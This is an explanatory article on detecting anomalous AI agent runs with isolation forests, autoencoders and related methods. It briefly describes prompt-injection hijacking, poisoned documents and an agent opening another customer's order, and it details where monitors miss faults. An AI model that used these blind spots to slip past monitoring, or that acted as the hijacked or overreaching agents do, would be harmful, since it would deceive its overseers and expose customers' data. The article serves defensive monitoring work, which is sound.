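# Anomaly detection for AI agents with isolation forests, Mahalanobis distance and autoencoders: how the methods work and what their reported results show

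## What does it mean to look for anomalies in an AI agent's behaviour?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning concerned with finding observations that do not fit the rest. Banks use it to detect card fraud, and factories use it to detect failing machines. Since about 2025, researchers have been applying it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions, such as calling tools, over several steps to complete a task. A detector compares the record of an agent's new run with the records of earlier runs.

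Much of this work relies on methods that predate AI agents. An Isolation Forest measures how quickly random cuts through the data separate one case from the others. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average, allowing for how the measurements normally vary together. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar input badly.

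### One run, and two ways for it to go wrong

An online shop's support agent might handle a message about a missing parcel in three steps. It reads the ticket, calls a tool that looks up the order, and sends a reply with the delivery date. Logging software records every model call, tool call and message, along with the time each took and the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The complete record of one run is called a trace, or in some papers a trajectory, and each action in it is a step. For *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected such traces with OpenTelemetry, a standard for following one request through a computer system. These traces group each tool or model call under the agent that made it. Real traces are longer than the one in this example; *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026)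 gives a median of 14 events for customer-service dialogues and 35 for coding runs, with one coding run reaching 250.

Suppose the order lookup returns nothing and the agent runs it forty times before replying. The trace now has 42 steps instead of three, and the running time and token count rise too, so counting steps is enough to detect the problem.

Now suppose the agent looks up the wrong order, one that belongs to a different customer, and puts that customer's address in the reply. The trace still has three steps, with the usual tools in the usual order and about the usual number of tokens. The fault shows only in the content, where the order number does not match the ticket. An algorithm given only the counts cannot separate this run from a good one. Pathak and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. On their larger dataset, the best classifier missed 13 of 438 anomalies. In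 their error analysis, they attributed such misses to short runs in which the agent went to the wrong tool without looping or raising an error.

### What studies count as an anomaly

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". If p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal behaviour at the point x, then x is an anomaly when p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small number τ. For a working agent p⁺ is unknown, so a detector has to estimate from past runs where the density is high and where it is low. An anomalous run may be harmless, because the definition concerns only rarity.

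Studies of agents usually look for something more specific, and their targets differ. Many look for task failures, where the agent does not deliver what the user asked for. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look within a failed run for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *TrajAD* (2026) concerns procedural errors, and its examples come from perturbing runs known to be good.

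Loops waste time and money even when the final answer is right. Pathak and colleagues define them strictly, so that a run contains a cycle if it invokes any agent or tool more than once. Under this definition, a single sensible retry after a network error would count as a cycle.

An agent can also be hijacked through indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or other text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. This case is different because the agent may execute every step competently, but for the attacker. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study detectors for this case in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*.

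An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker, by accessing data or taking actions that its job doesn't require, as the support agent did when it opened another customer's order. For agents of that type, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests tracking the volume of outgoing e-mail and the number of retrievals that cross from one customer's data to another's.

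These targets overlap, and the labels in published datasets often mix them. Pathak and colleagues set out to find "silent" failures, which produce no clear error signal, yet one of their three grounds for calling a trace anomalous is a recorded error status. In their smaller dataset, 285 of the 573 anomalous traces have a recorded error status. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of hijacking attacks, includes attacks meant only to stop the agent from finishing its work. Abbasi and colleagues point out that the benchmark labels a run under these attacks as compromised exactly when the agent did not complete the user's task, so successful attacks and ordinary failures get the same label.

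The mixing matters because some targets are far easier to detect than others. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on seven failure scenarios in systems of several cooperating agents, including hallucination, bias, several kinds of prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's stored documents. Half of the test runs were anomalous, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their combined detector had a reported average accuracy of 75.0%, but its accuracy varied widely between scenarios. It was right on 94.1% of runs in a scenario similar to the forty lookups, where planted instructions sent the agent from one deceptive link to the next. Its accuracy fell to 47.7% with poisoned documents, where the damage is in the text.

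A task can also succeed despite an anomalous step. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents solve generated escape-room puzzles and checked every action against a known answer. Between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the team went on to solve, depending on the backbone (the language model that drives the agents). Ma and colleagues call these failed actions "silent", but Pathak and colleagues use the word differently.

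### Why teams want detectors that need no labelled failures

The direct approach, training a classifier on runs labelled good or bad, requires expensive labels. Zhang and colleagues had three experts annotate 184 failed runs with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per run, and marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain. Ma and colleagues estimate that this procedure costs about $9.20 per trace at $20 an hour. They estimate about $38 per trace for another dataset, TRAIL, where one person annotates each trace and four more verify it.

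Deciding whether a run is normal can take less work than locating a fault in it. Pathak and colleagues had an expert write down the expected path once for each prompt, and a script then labelled every run of that prompt. This works when the prompts are known in advance and each has one right path, which isn't the case for prompts from customers of a live support agent.

The other difficulty, which money does not solve, is that new failures have no examples. A team that has just launched an agent has no record of its failures, and a record would help only in part. As *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out, a classifier learns to recognise anomalies that resemble the ones in its training data, and anomalies do not have to resemble one another. Failures also change when a team changes the agent's underlying model, so labels gathered on one model's failures may be of little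 use for detecting the next model's. In the escape rooms of Ma and colleagues, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in only 46.2% of the steps that required picking out a real clue among distractions, while agents on each of the other four models succeeded in more than 97%.

Ordinary runs accumulate without extra effort, which makes it attractive to learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag whatever departs from it.

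### From traces to an alert

Detectors of this kind follow the same steps. A team first collects reference data, the traces from which the detector learns what is normal. It then turns each trace into features, which are numbers such as the count of tool calls, the total running time, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together). The detector uses these features to compute an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual traces. The team picks a threshold, and a score at or above it raises an alert. Abbasi and colleagues write this condition as f(τ) ≥ θ, where f(τ) is the score of trace τ and θ is the threshold.

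Solomon and colleagues, for example, simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application and logged every agent start, model call and tool use. One autoencoder received execution figures such as duration and token count, another received embeddings of the text the models wrote, and a third combined the internal representations of both. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error, which is the difference between an autoencoder's input and its output.

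They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, a measure defined below, on a validation set of 200 runs, half of them anomalous. The detector was trained only on harmless runs, but they used 100 known failures to set the threshold. A team without labelled failures cannot do this, but it can use its reference data to set the threshold at a score that, say, 1% of ordinary runs would exceed. That determines the expected number of false alarms, but not how many real anomalies the detector will catch.

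Responses to an alert vary. Abbasi and colleagues assume that the detector scores each session after it ends and that an analyst reviews any session that triggers an alert. *TrajAD* proposes halting the agent before its next step. AWS recommends saving the agent's state and then revoking its credentials automatically. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but with automatic containment it cuts off an agent that was doing its job.

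### Unsupervised, one-class and supervised detectors

The reference data determine what kind of detector a team has. An unsupervised detector learns from unlabelled data, which may contain anomalies. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, say this setting uses only the dataset's internal structure. Ruff and colleagues model such data as a mixture in which a share 1 − η comes from normal behaviour and a share η, the contamination rate, comes from anomalies. The larger η is, the more the detector learns to treat anomalies as normal. If the support agent had leaked addresses every day for a month, a detector trained on that month's traces would treat the leaks as fairly ordinary.

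A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous runs. A one-class detector learns only from data that the team believes to be normal. That belief may be wrong, and Ruff and colleagues consider it rare to have training data that someone has confidently verified as entirely normal.

Papers use "semi-supervised" and "unsupervised" in different ways. Pathak and colleagues call Isolation Forest "semi-supervised" because they count it among the methods that model only normal behaviour. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) lists the same algorithm as "unsupervised". *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a paper on radar signals, calls training on only normal samples "unsupervised". Ruff and colleagues call the use of "semi-supervised" for normal-only training "confusing terminology" and reserve the word for settings with a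 few labelled examples, including anomalies. Ma and colleagues follow that usage, and their semi-supervised detectors see labels for 5% of the anomalies. An algorithm's name therefore doesn't show which kind of training was used, so a reader has to check what the training data contained.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

A detector that labels each run normal or anomalous can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose the support agent completes 1,000 runs and 50 of them are anomalous, a base rate of 5%. The detector's results, invented for this example, are as follows.

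| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous run | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Normal run | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

- The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal runs that it flags: 95 / 950 = 10%.
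- Precision is the share of alerts that are real anomalies: 40 / 135 = 29.6%.
- Accuracy is the share of all runs that it classifies correctly: (40 + 855) / 1,000 = 89.5%, although a detector that never raised an alert would reach 95%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which equals twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus both kinds of error: 80 / (80 + 95 + 10) = 0.43.

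Some papers, including that of Pathak and colleagues, report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for detecting anomalies and the F1 for detecting normal runs. In the example, these are 0.43 and 0.94, so the macro-F1 is 0.69, which makes the same alerts look much better than the anomaly F1 does.

Precision differs from the detection rate and the false-positive rate in that it depends on how common anomalies are. With π for the base rate, TPR for the detection rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, Abbasi and colleagues write it as

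precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Putting in 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10 gives 0.04 / 0.135, the same 29.6% as the table.

All of these figures are for one threshold and would change with another. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. A value of 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal case, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

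Ma and colleagues used this measure to compare 25 detectors that scored single actions in their escape rooms. The best supervised detector reached 0.88 and the best one-class detector 0.70. Among the unsupervised methods, only language models prompted without examples found a meaningful signal, at 0.54 to 0.60. Detection was therefore worse without labelled failures, even where omitting them saved the cost of annotation.

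## How is an agent's activity turned into numbers that a detector can score?

An agent's trace is mostly text, but a detector scores numbers, so someone has to decide what counts as one case and which numbers describe it. These decisions limit what any detector can find, because a fault that doesn't alter those numbers has no effect on the anomaly score.

*TrajAD* represents an agent's activity as T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}, where I is the task. At each step t, the agent writes a thought rₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, such as a tool's output.

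### Steps, traces, sessions and agents

Pathak and colleagues treat each whole trace as one case and describe it with 16 features. This suits faults that affect the whole run, such as an agent making forty lookups instead of one. But an alert on a trace doesn't show where the fault is, so an analyst may have to read dozens of steps.

A session can contain several traces, for example when a customer sends three requests in one conversation. An attacker who extracts a few addresses with each request may keep every trace within the usual range, so only the session's total stands out. An agent's weekly totals can reveal even slower misuse, such as one unneeded order opened in each of a hundred sessions, but the alert comes much later.

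Scoring single steps can locate a fault and give a chance to halt the agent. But whether a step is right often depends on context. Looking up an order, for example, is right or wrong depending on what the ticket asked for. Ma and colleagues therefore describe each action partly by an embedding of all the agents' output up to that point. An early error stays in that text and affects the features of later steps. In puzzles with several failed actions, their 25 detectors caught on average 29% of the first failures and 47% of those in the middle, so an alert may point to a consequence of the fault rather than the fault itself. The detectors also caught only 29% of the last failures, so accumulated text cannot fully explain the differences.

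A bad step is also harder to define than a bad run. Zhang and colleagues look for a single decisive step in each failed run. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, count every erroneous step that contributes to the failure and the agent does not later correct. A detector working during the run cannot apply this definition, because the later steps have not happened yet.

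### One run as a row of numbers

The support agent's good run might leave this log, with invented figures:

| Step | Tool | Time (s) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_ticket | 1.0 | 20 |
| 2 | look_up_order | 1.4 | 30 |
| 3 | send_reply | 2.2 | 110 |

Adding up the columns and counting the tools turns the log into a feature vector, with one number per feature. The next table compares this vector with the vectors for the two faulty runs.

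| Feature | Good run | Forty lookups | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3 | 42 | 3 |
| Distinct tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total time (s) | 4.6 | 59.2 | 4.7 |
| Output tokens | 160 | 1,330 | 158 |
| Lookup followed by lookup | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| Action entropy (bits) | 1.58 | 0.32 | 1.58 |

Action entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its steps across tools. It equals −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of steps that use tool k. Three tools used once each give log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and the forty lookups reduce this to 0.32 bits. The wrong-order run has almost the same vector as the good run.

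### What counts, timings and paths reveal

Solomon and colleagues compute 35 such features for each agent's turn, including the longest gap between an agent's iterations, the variance of output lengths, the number of failed tool calls and how often the word "Error" appears in the model's output.

Two of their attacks on a trip-planning application show the strengths and limits of these features. In the first, a malicious prompt made the model write in a format that the agent could not parse, which used up time and tokens. The autoencoder that received only the execution features caught every attacked run. The second attack planted an instruction that took effect only for an agent with a certain name. The same autoencoder caught 57.8% of these runs, perhaps because a changed answer need not take longer to write than a correct one. The false-positive rate was 40% in both cases.

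The agents' underlying model also affects how clearly a fault shows up in the counts. For biased answers, accuracy with these features was 58.6% when the agents ran on GPT-4o mini and 80.5% on o3-mini.

Path features describe which agents and tools a run used and in what order. Pathak and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to the decisions of two detectors, one trained on labelled data and the other on data without anomalies. The numbers of tools, steps, distinct steps and agents contributed most in both, although these counts partly overlap with the labelling rule, which treated any repeated call as an anomaly.

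Counting transitions, or how often one agent or tool directly follows another, preserves some of the order. Of the two systems that Pathak and colleagues studied, the one with more traces has 3 agents and 9 tools. That gives 12 × 12 = 144 possible ordered pairs, and a short run leaves nearly all of them at zero. Ma and colleagues instead draw a graph with an arrow from each agent to the one that acts next, and attach the text passed between them to the arrow.

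The order of an agent's events can be enough to detect an attack. Solomon and colleagues tested LogBERT, a neural network that learns to fill in hidden events in normal event sequences. It reached 95.9% accuracy on an attack that used planted links to send the agent from page to page. Its accuracy was 50.5%, no better than guessing, on an attack triggered by an agent's name, because the events followed their usual order.

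### What text embeddings add

Solomon and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both represent content with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public embedding model that turns a piece of text into 384 numbers. On the attack triggered by an agent's name, the autoencoder that received embeddings detected 68.4% of attacked runs with a false-positive rate of 23.4%, and both figures were better than those of the autoencoder that received execution features. On the attack that used poisoned documents, accuracy was 71.5% with embeddings and 52.3% with execution features.

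Embeddings capture a change of subject much better than a changed digit. Two replies that differ only in the order number and address are similar texts, so their embeddings lie close together. A hand-written feature that is 1 if the order number in the lookup appears in the ticket and 0 otherwise would separate the wrong-order run from the good one, but someone has to think of that fault beforehand.

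A step can also look normal in itself but be wrong for the task. In one example from *Trajectory Guard*, an agent handling a telephone customer's requests also searches for new applications to download. An embedding of the trace without the task doesn't directly show this mismatch. *Trajectory Guard* therefore trained an embedding model to place each trace near its own task, which raised F1 to about 0.82, from at most 0.69 with standard detectors on ready-made embeddings. The improvement did not transfer well between trace formats.

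### Reading the model's internal activations

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations can contain information that does not appear in the text. Yeh and colleagues represent an agent's step by one layer's activations while the model writes the action, using either the last token's values or the average over all tokens.

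Reading a model's activations requires access to the model's internals, which a team using a closed model through an API does not have. The team could run the finished trace through an open model and record its activations, but these would show how a different model processes the text.

The evidence for using activations is promising but indirect. Yeh and colleagues' detector, trained on only 100 successful traces, had a higher F1 than prompted language models, by 20% on familiar kinds of task and 7% on unfamiliar ones. But it also models the order of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the activations. Ma and colleagues recommend hidden activations for failures of logic, which they found hard to detect from surface features, but none of their 25 detectors used activations. Activations also cannot reveal a false document in the database if nothing in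 the model's training or input suggests that it is false.

### How averaging hides a bad step

Traces differ in length, but many detectors need the same number of features for each trace. A common solution is to embed every step and average the embeddings, m = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. If one embedding moves by a distance d and the others stay fixed, the average moves by only d/n, so a bad step that moves its embedding by d in a 20-step trace shifts the average by d/20.

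How much averaging weakens the signal depends on how much the averages of normal traces vary. The steps of one trace share a subject, so differences between traces, such as one about a parcel and one about a refund, don't average out. Where these differences dominate, averaging over twenty steps weakens the signal by close to the full factor of twenty. If steps instead varied independently with standard deviation σ, their average would have a standard deviation of only σ/√n. The shift relative to this noise would be d/(σ√n), so averaging over twenty steps would weaken the signal by a factor of about 4.5.

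*Trajectory Guard* tested averaged embeddings on traces into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three bad steps. An Isolation Forest reached an F1 of 0.53, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around normal data) 0.55, and a variational autoencoder 0.69. Flagging every trace would have scored about 0.63. The paper attributes the weak results to dilution, in which averaging with normal steps hides the bad ones, but its two printed examples don't fit that explanation well. Two of the six steps are inserted in one example and two of the four in the other, so a third or a half of the displacement remains after averaging. Embeddings that barely separate good steps from bad ones may account for more of the failure.

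### Alternatives to the average, and their costs

A team can score every step and use the highest score as the trace's score. This keeps the full displacement d. But normal steps occasionally score high too, so longer traces are more likely to raise false alarms.

Another option is a sequence model, a neural network that reads the steps in order. The one in *Trajectory Guard* compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and rebuilds it from them, and it also learns to match traces with tasks. It reached an F1 of 0.92 on the same kind of synthetic faults. When trained only to rebuild sequences, it reached 0.75 on validation data, so comparing the trace with the task accounted for much of the gain. Scoring a trace took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with less than 1 for the Isolation Forest. F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to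 0.87 on traces of eleven or more, because 128 numbers represent a long run less accurately, which makes good long runs look anomalous. *From Anomalies to Failures* found that many real traces are that long.

A third option is to score each step separately. Yeh and colleagues predict the activations that a successful run would have at each point and use the squared distance from the actual activations as the score. They flag either a fixed number of top-scoring steps or all steps above a threshold taken from successful runs. *TripletAD* (2026) scores steps in embedding space and picks the highest. Both detectors were tested on runs already known to be faulty, so these tests do not show how often they would raise a false alarm on a successful run.

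The chance of finding the step by picking at random also varies greatly. *TripletAD* reports 3.3% for ALFWorld traces, which average 30 steps, and 46.7% for LVBench traces, which have two or three.

Different kinds of steps also need to be treated separately. In the escape rooms of Ma and colleagues, agents failed at 42.7% of the actions that calculate a final instrument reading but at only 0.5% of those that check whether a puzzle is solved. A score that reflected only the kind of action could therefore achieve a respectable overall AUROC. This may have happened with DOMINANT, a detector that works on the graph of agents. Its AUROC was 0.70 over all actions but averaged 0.45 within each of the seven kinds, slightly worse than chance. *TripletAD* reduces the problem by fitting one detector per type of agent.

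### Putting unlike numbers on one scale

A running time in milliseconds may be in the thousands, while a tool success rate stays between 0 and 1, so the running time would dominate an ordinary distance calculation. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's average in the reference data and divide by its standard deviation. This fails for a feature that never varied in that data, such as a count of tool errors that was always zero, because it would mean dividing by zero. Such a feature needs a separate rule, since its first change may be important.

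Token counts and times are skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones that inflate the standard deviation. Suppose that 49 reference runs used 160 output tokens each and one used 3,000. The forty-lookup run, with 1,330 tokens, is 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If we replace every count with its logarithm, the same run is 5.0 standard deviations above the average.

Tool names have no natural order, so numbering them from 1 to 9 would place tool 9 far from tool 1 for no reason. It is better to give each tool its own column, containing a 1 when the tool is used or a count of its uses. A tool added after the team collects its reference data has no column, so the team must either reserve one for unknown tools or refit the detector.

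Joining telemetry to embeddings creates a further imbalance. Ma and colleagues represent each action with 12 duration and token figures and 384 embedding values, so telemetry makes up 3% of the vector. If all 396 features were standardised, independent and normally distributed, an ordinary action's squared distance from the average would be about 396, with a standard deviation of 28. A call duration four standard deviations too long would be conspicuous by itself, but it adds only about 16 to that total. Dividing each group of features by the square root of the number of features in it gives the two groups equal weight. A team can also compress the embeddings first or fit a separate detector to each group.

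Weighting every feature group equally isn't always best, because an uninformative group adds noise. With poisoned documents, the combined detector of Solomon and colleagues reached 47.7% accuracy, compared with 71.5% from text alone. That detector joins the compressed representations after training. Joining the raw features before training instead raised accuracy to 71.9%, but for hallucinations it lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 67.7%. Averaged over their seven scenarios, joining the raw features was more accurate, at 79.3% against 75.0%. A team without labelled failures can't make this comparison.

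## How does an Isolation Forest flag an unusual agent run?

An Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the rows of a feature table at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each run from the rest. Unusual runs tend to need fewer splits. When Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in 2008, they contrasted it with detectors that build a profile of normal points and look for departures from that profile.

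### From random cuts to a score

Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, set out the original algorithm before changing it. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of n runs from the reference data.
2. Pick a feature at random, then a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the subsample. Runs below the value go to the left branch and the rest go to the right.
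3. Repeat step 2 within each branch until a run is alone or the branch is log₂ n cuts deep, rounded up.
4. Build many such trees, each from a new subsample.

By default, Weka's *IsolationForest*, an open-source implementation, builds 100 trees from subsamples of 256. For 256 runs the depth limit is eight cuts.

To score a run x, the program sends it down every tree and counts the cuts along the way. This count is the path length h(x). If the run reaches the depth limit in a group of m runs, the program adds c(m), an estimate of the cuts still needed to separate them. The score is

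s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

E[h(x)] is the average path length over all trees, and H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln i + 0.577. The term c(n) is the average path length in a random tree of n points, and dividing by it puts path lengths on a common scale. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12 and c(n) is 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. A run with an average path of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.2) = 0.71. A run with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter.

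### Six runs of the support agent

The table below adds three healthy runs, with invented figures, to the support agent's good run and two faulty ones. The last two columns give the average path and score over all the trees that random cuts could produce. Each tree contains all six runs, has no depth limit and cuts only on features that still vary within a branch.

| Run | Output tokens | Tool calls | Duration (s) | Average path | Score |
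|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty lookups | 1,330 | 42 | 59.2 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Refund | 240 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Two parcels | 190 | 4 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| Short query | 145 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| Good run | 160 | 3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.35 |
| Wrong order | 158 | 3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.35 |

Suppose the first cut is on tokens. The values range from 145 to 1,330, a span of 1,185 tokens, and the gap between the refund run and the forty-lookup run covers 1,090 of them. A random cut therefore isolates the forty-lookup run with probability 1,090/1,185, or 92%. The probability is 95% for tool calls and 94% for duration, so averaged over the three features, the first cut isolates this run 94% of the time.

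The first cut can never isolate the wrong-order run, because it is never the only run with the highest or lowest value of a feature. It ties with the good run for the lowest anomaly score, so the forest ranks it as one of the two most normal runs even though it leaked a customer's address.

Changing a feature's units doesn't affect these scores, because each cut compares values within one feature. Taking logarithms narrows the gap between the forty-lookup run and the others, which lowers that run's chance of isolation at the first cut from 94% to 78%, even though it made the run stand out more when measured in standard deviations.

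The choice of reference data matters more. If the team builds the forest from the other five runs and then scores the forty-lookup run as a new case, every cut falls within the range of those five runs. The new run therefore always goes the same way as the refund run, which has the highest value in every column, and both have an average path of 1.5 and a score of 0.66. A run with four thousand lookups would also score 0.66. A team that trains the forest only on normal runs should therefore add a separate check for values outside the reference range.

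### Why small subsamples help

More data can make an Isolation Forest worse. One reason is masking, in which similar anomalies make each other harder to isolate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reference traces are nearly identical loops. If a tree used all the traces, then even if its first cut split off all the loops, separating one loop from the other 99 would take about c(100) = 8.4 more cuts, giving it a score of 0.69. A subsample of 256 contains only two or three of the loops. With three, separating one after the same first cut takes about 1.7 more cuts, and its score is 0.83.

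Swamping is the opposite error, in which a detector mistakes normal runs for anomalies because they lie close to real ones. A long but healthy refund run might lie near the looping runs and take almost as few cuts to isolate. Subsampling thins out both groups, which widens the gaps between them and makes a random cut more likely to separate them. Each tree also contains different runs, so a nearby anomaly affects a normal run's path length in only some of the trees being averaged.

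Small subsamples also make the method fast. Liu and colleagues report that its running time grows linearly with the amount of data and that it needs little memory.

Subsampling doesn't change the proportion of anomalies, however. If a software bug sends 20% of runs into the same loop, a subsample of 256 contains about 51 of them. Under the same assumption about the first cut, a looping run scores 0.58 and an average normal run scores 0.48. Unusual but healthy runs at the edge of the normal group can easily score higher than 0.58. The same can happen when an attacker sends one malicious e-mail template to hundreds of sessions, because the hijacked runs resemble one another.

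Clustered anomalies are difficult for other detectors too. *Mass*, by Ting, Tan and Liu, presents evidence that ranking points by distance or density fails to order these anomalies accurately. SCiForest, a 2010 variant of the Isolation Forest, addresses them by searching for a good slanted cut instead of taking a random one. *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (Cortes, 2024), the manual for a free software package, lists SCiForest alongside the standard and extended forests, so a team can compare all three with little extra programming.

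### Straight cuts and broken correlations

Each cut in the standard forest uses one feature, so the forest can miss a run whose values are ordinary separately but not together. Suppose the support agent has two kinds of normal run. Order queries take ten tool calls and end in a short reply, while policy questions take one call and end in a long reply. A run with ten calls and a long reply fits neither kind, but the forest may need about as many cuts to isolate it as to isolate a normal run. This is because the cuts that separate order queries from one another by number of calls can also pass through the region where this run lies, as can the cuts that separate policy questions from one another by length of reply.

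Hariri and colleagues showed the effect with two round clusters of points, centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The standard forest also gave low anomaly scores to the regions near (0, 0) and (10, 10), which contained no data. They call these regions "ghost" clusters. After training on 2,000 points and adding 200 anomalies, they measured an AUROC of 0.869.

Their extended forest replaces the single-feature cut with a slanted one. At each branch it draws a random direction n and a random point p within the range of the data, and sends a run x to the left if (x − p) · n ≤ 0. With two features the cut is a line at a random angle, and with more it is a flat surface that can depend on all of them. The ghost clusters disappeared, and AUROC on the same example rose to 0.999.

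Hariri and colleagues designed that example to expose the flaw, and the improvement on real data was smaller. AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite data and from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data. They found no appreciable difference in computing time. However, slanted cuts add different kinds of quantities together, so a team using them has to put the features on one scale first.

### Curved boundaries and the deep variant

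Slanted cuts are still straight, which is a problem when normal runs surround an anomaly. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a ring of normal points around a few anomalies. A straight cut that reaches the anomalies also passes through the ring.

To fix this, they transform the data before cutting it. They pass each case through 50 small neural networks with random, untrained weights and build six ordinary isolation trees on each network's output. The networks bend the data, so a straight cut through their output corresponds to a curved cut through the original features, and some of the 50 transformations may move the inner points away from the ring. The score also includes how far a case lies from each cut, since a large distance suggests a sparse region.

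Xu and colleagues compared the variants on ten datasets, including network attacks, card fraud and text, but no agent traces. The deep forest had a mean AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.836 for the standard forest. The extended forest averaged 0.888 on nine datasets and ran out of memory on the tenth. The deep forest's advantage varied by dataset. On card fraud it scored 0.953 and the standard forest 0.950, and on one of four additional datasets of chemical structures the standard forest did better, at 0.733 against 0.701. The deep forest's developers ran these tests themselves, so the results are a good reason to try it but weaker evidence that it would bring similar gains on agent traces.

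### When most columns are irrelevant

Text embeddings can also hide an anomaly in a single column, because random cuts rarely use that column. The Isolation Forest of Ma and colleagues had 396 columns for each action, nearly all of them embedding values. If an action is unusual only in its longest model call, each random cut has a 1 in 396 chance of using the relevant column. A path of eight cuts would include it in only 2% of trees, or two trees in a forest of 100. Shortening those two paths from ten cuts to four would raise the action's score by about 0.004. This may be one reason why the forest's AUROC on their data was only 0.54.

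Liu and colleagues nevertheless report good results on data with many irrelevant attributes. Xu and colleagues found that the standard forest reached 0.905 on a drug-design dataset with 139,352 columns. This may be because the anomalies have unusual values in thousands of columns, so almost any choice of columns will reveal them. *PIDForest*, another tree-based method, is based on the opposite intuition, that relatively few attribute values set an anomaly apart. An agent's overlong call fits that description, whereas a reply on the wrong subject would change many embedding values.

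Slanted cuts do not remove irrelevant columns, because each cut mixes the useful column with all the others. On a text dataset with 9,468 columns, Xu and colleagues measured 0.854 for the extended forest and 0.853 for the standard one. Their deep forest reached 0.930, so random transformations may help with this kind of data. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) instead steers the random cuts towards chosen features. A team could use it to give timings more influence than embeddings, if it already knows which features matter. Fitting a separate forest to each group of features is simpler.

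### What the contamination setting does

The forest gives each trace a score, but the team still needs a threshold to decide which traces to flag. In scikit-learn and PyOD, the Python libraries Ma and colleagues used for their tabular detectors, the "contamination" setting can determine this threshold. If a team sets it to 0.05 and fits the forest to 1,000 traces, the software chooses a threshold that flags about 50 of them as anomalies.

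With contamination set to 0.05, an Isolation Forest flags 50 of 1,000 reference traces, however many are faulty. If only 10 are faulty, at least 40 of the 50 alerts are false. If 200 are faulty, the forest misses at least 150 of them. PyOD's default is 0.1, which marks about a tenth of the reference traces as anomalous even when all of them are healthy. The setting doesn't change the trees or the ranking of the runs, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

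The contamination setting is the user's guess at the contamination rate η, the true share of anomalies in the training data, and the software cannot check that guess. Xu and colleagues varied the true rate from 0% to 10% and found that detectors generally got worse as it rose.

The same threshold applies to new runs, but the share it flags can change. If half of tomorrow's runs loop, far more than 5% may exceed the threshold. A sudden rise in alerts can therefore be informative even if the original guess was wrong.

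Scikit-learn's automatic option doesn't require the guess. It flags scores above 0.5, which correspond to paths shorter than c(n). In the six-run example, this would flag both the healthy refund run and the run with forty lookups. Ma and colleagues instead set the threshold from the known number of anomalies in their test set, but a team monitoring a live agent doesn't know that number. The team can choose the setting based on how many alerts its analysts have time to review, and estimate the true share of anomalies separately by checking a random sample of runs.

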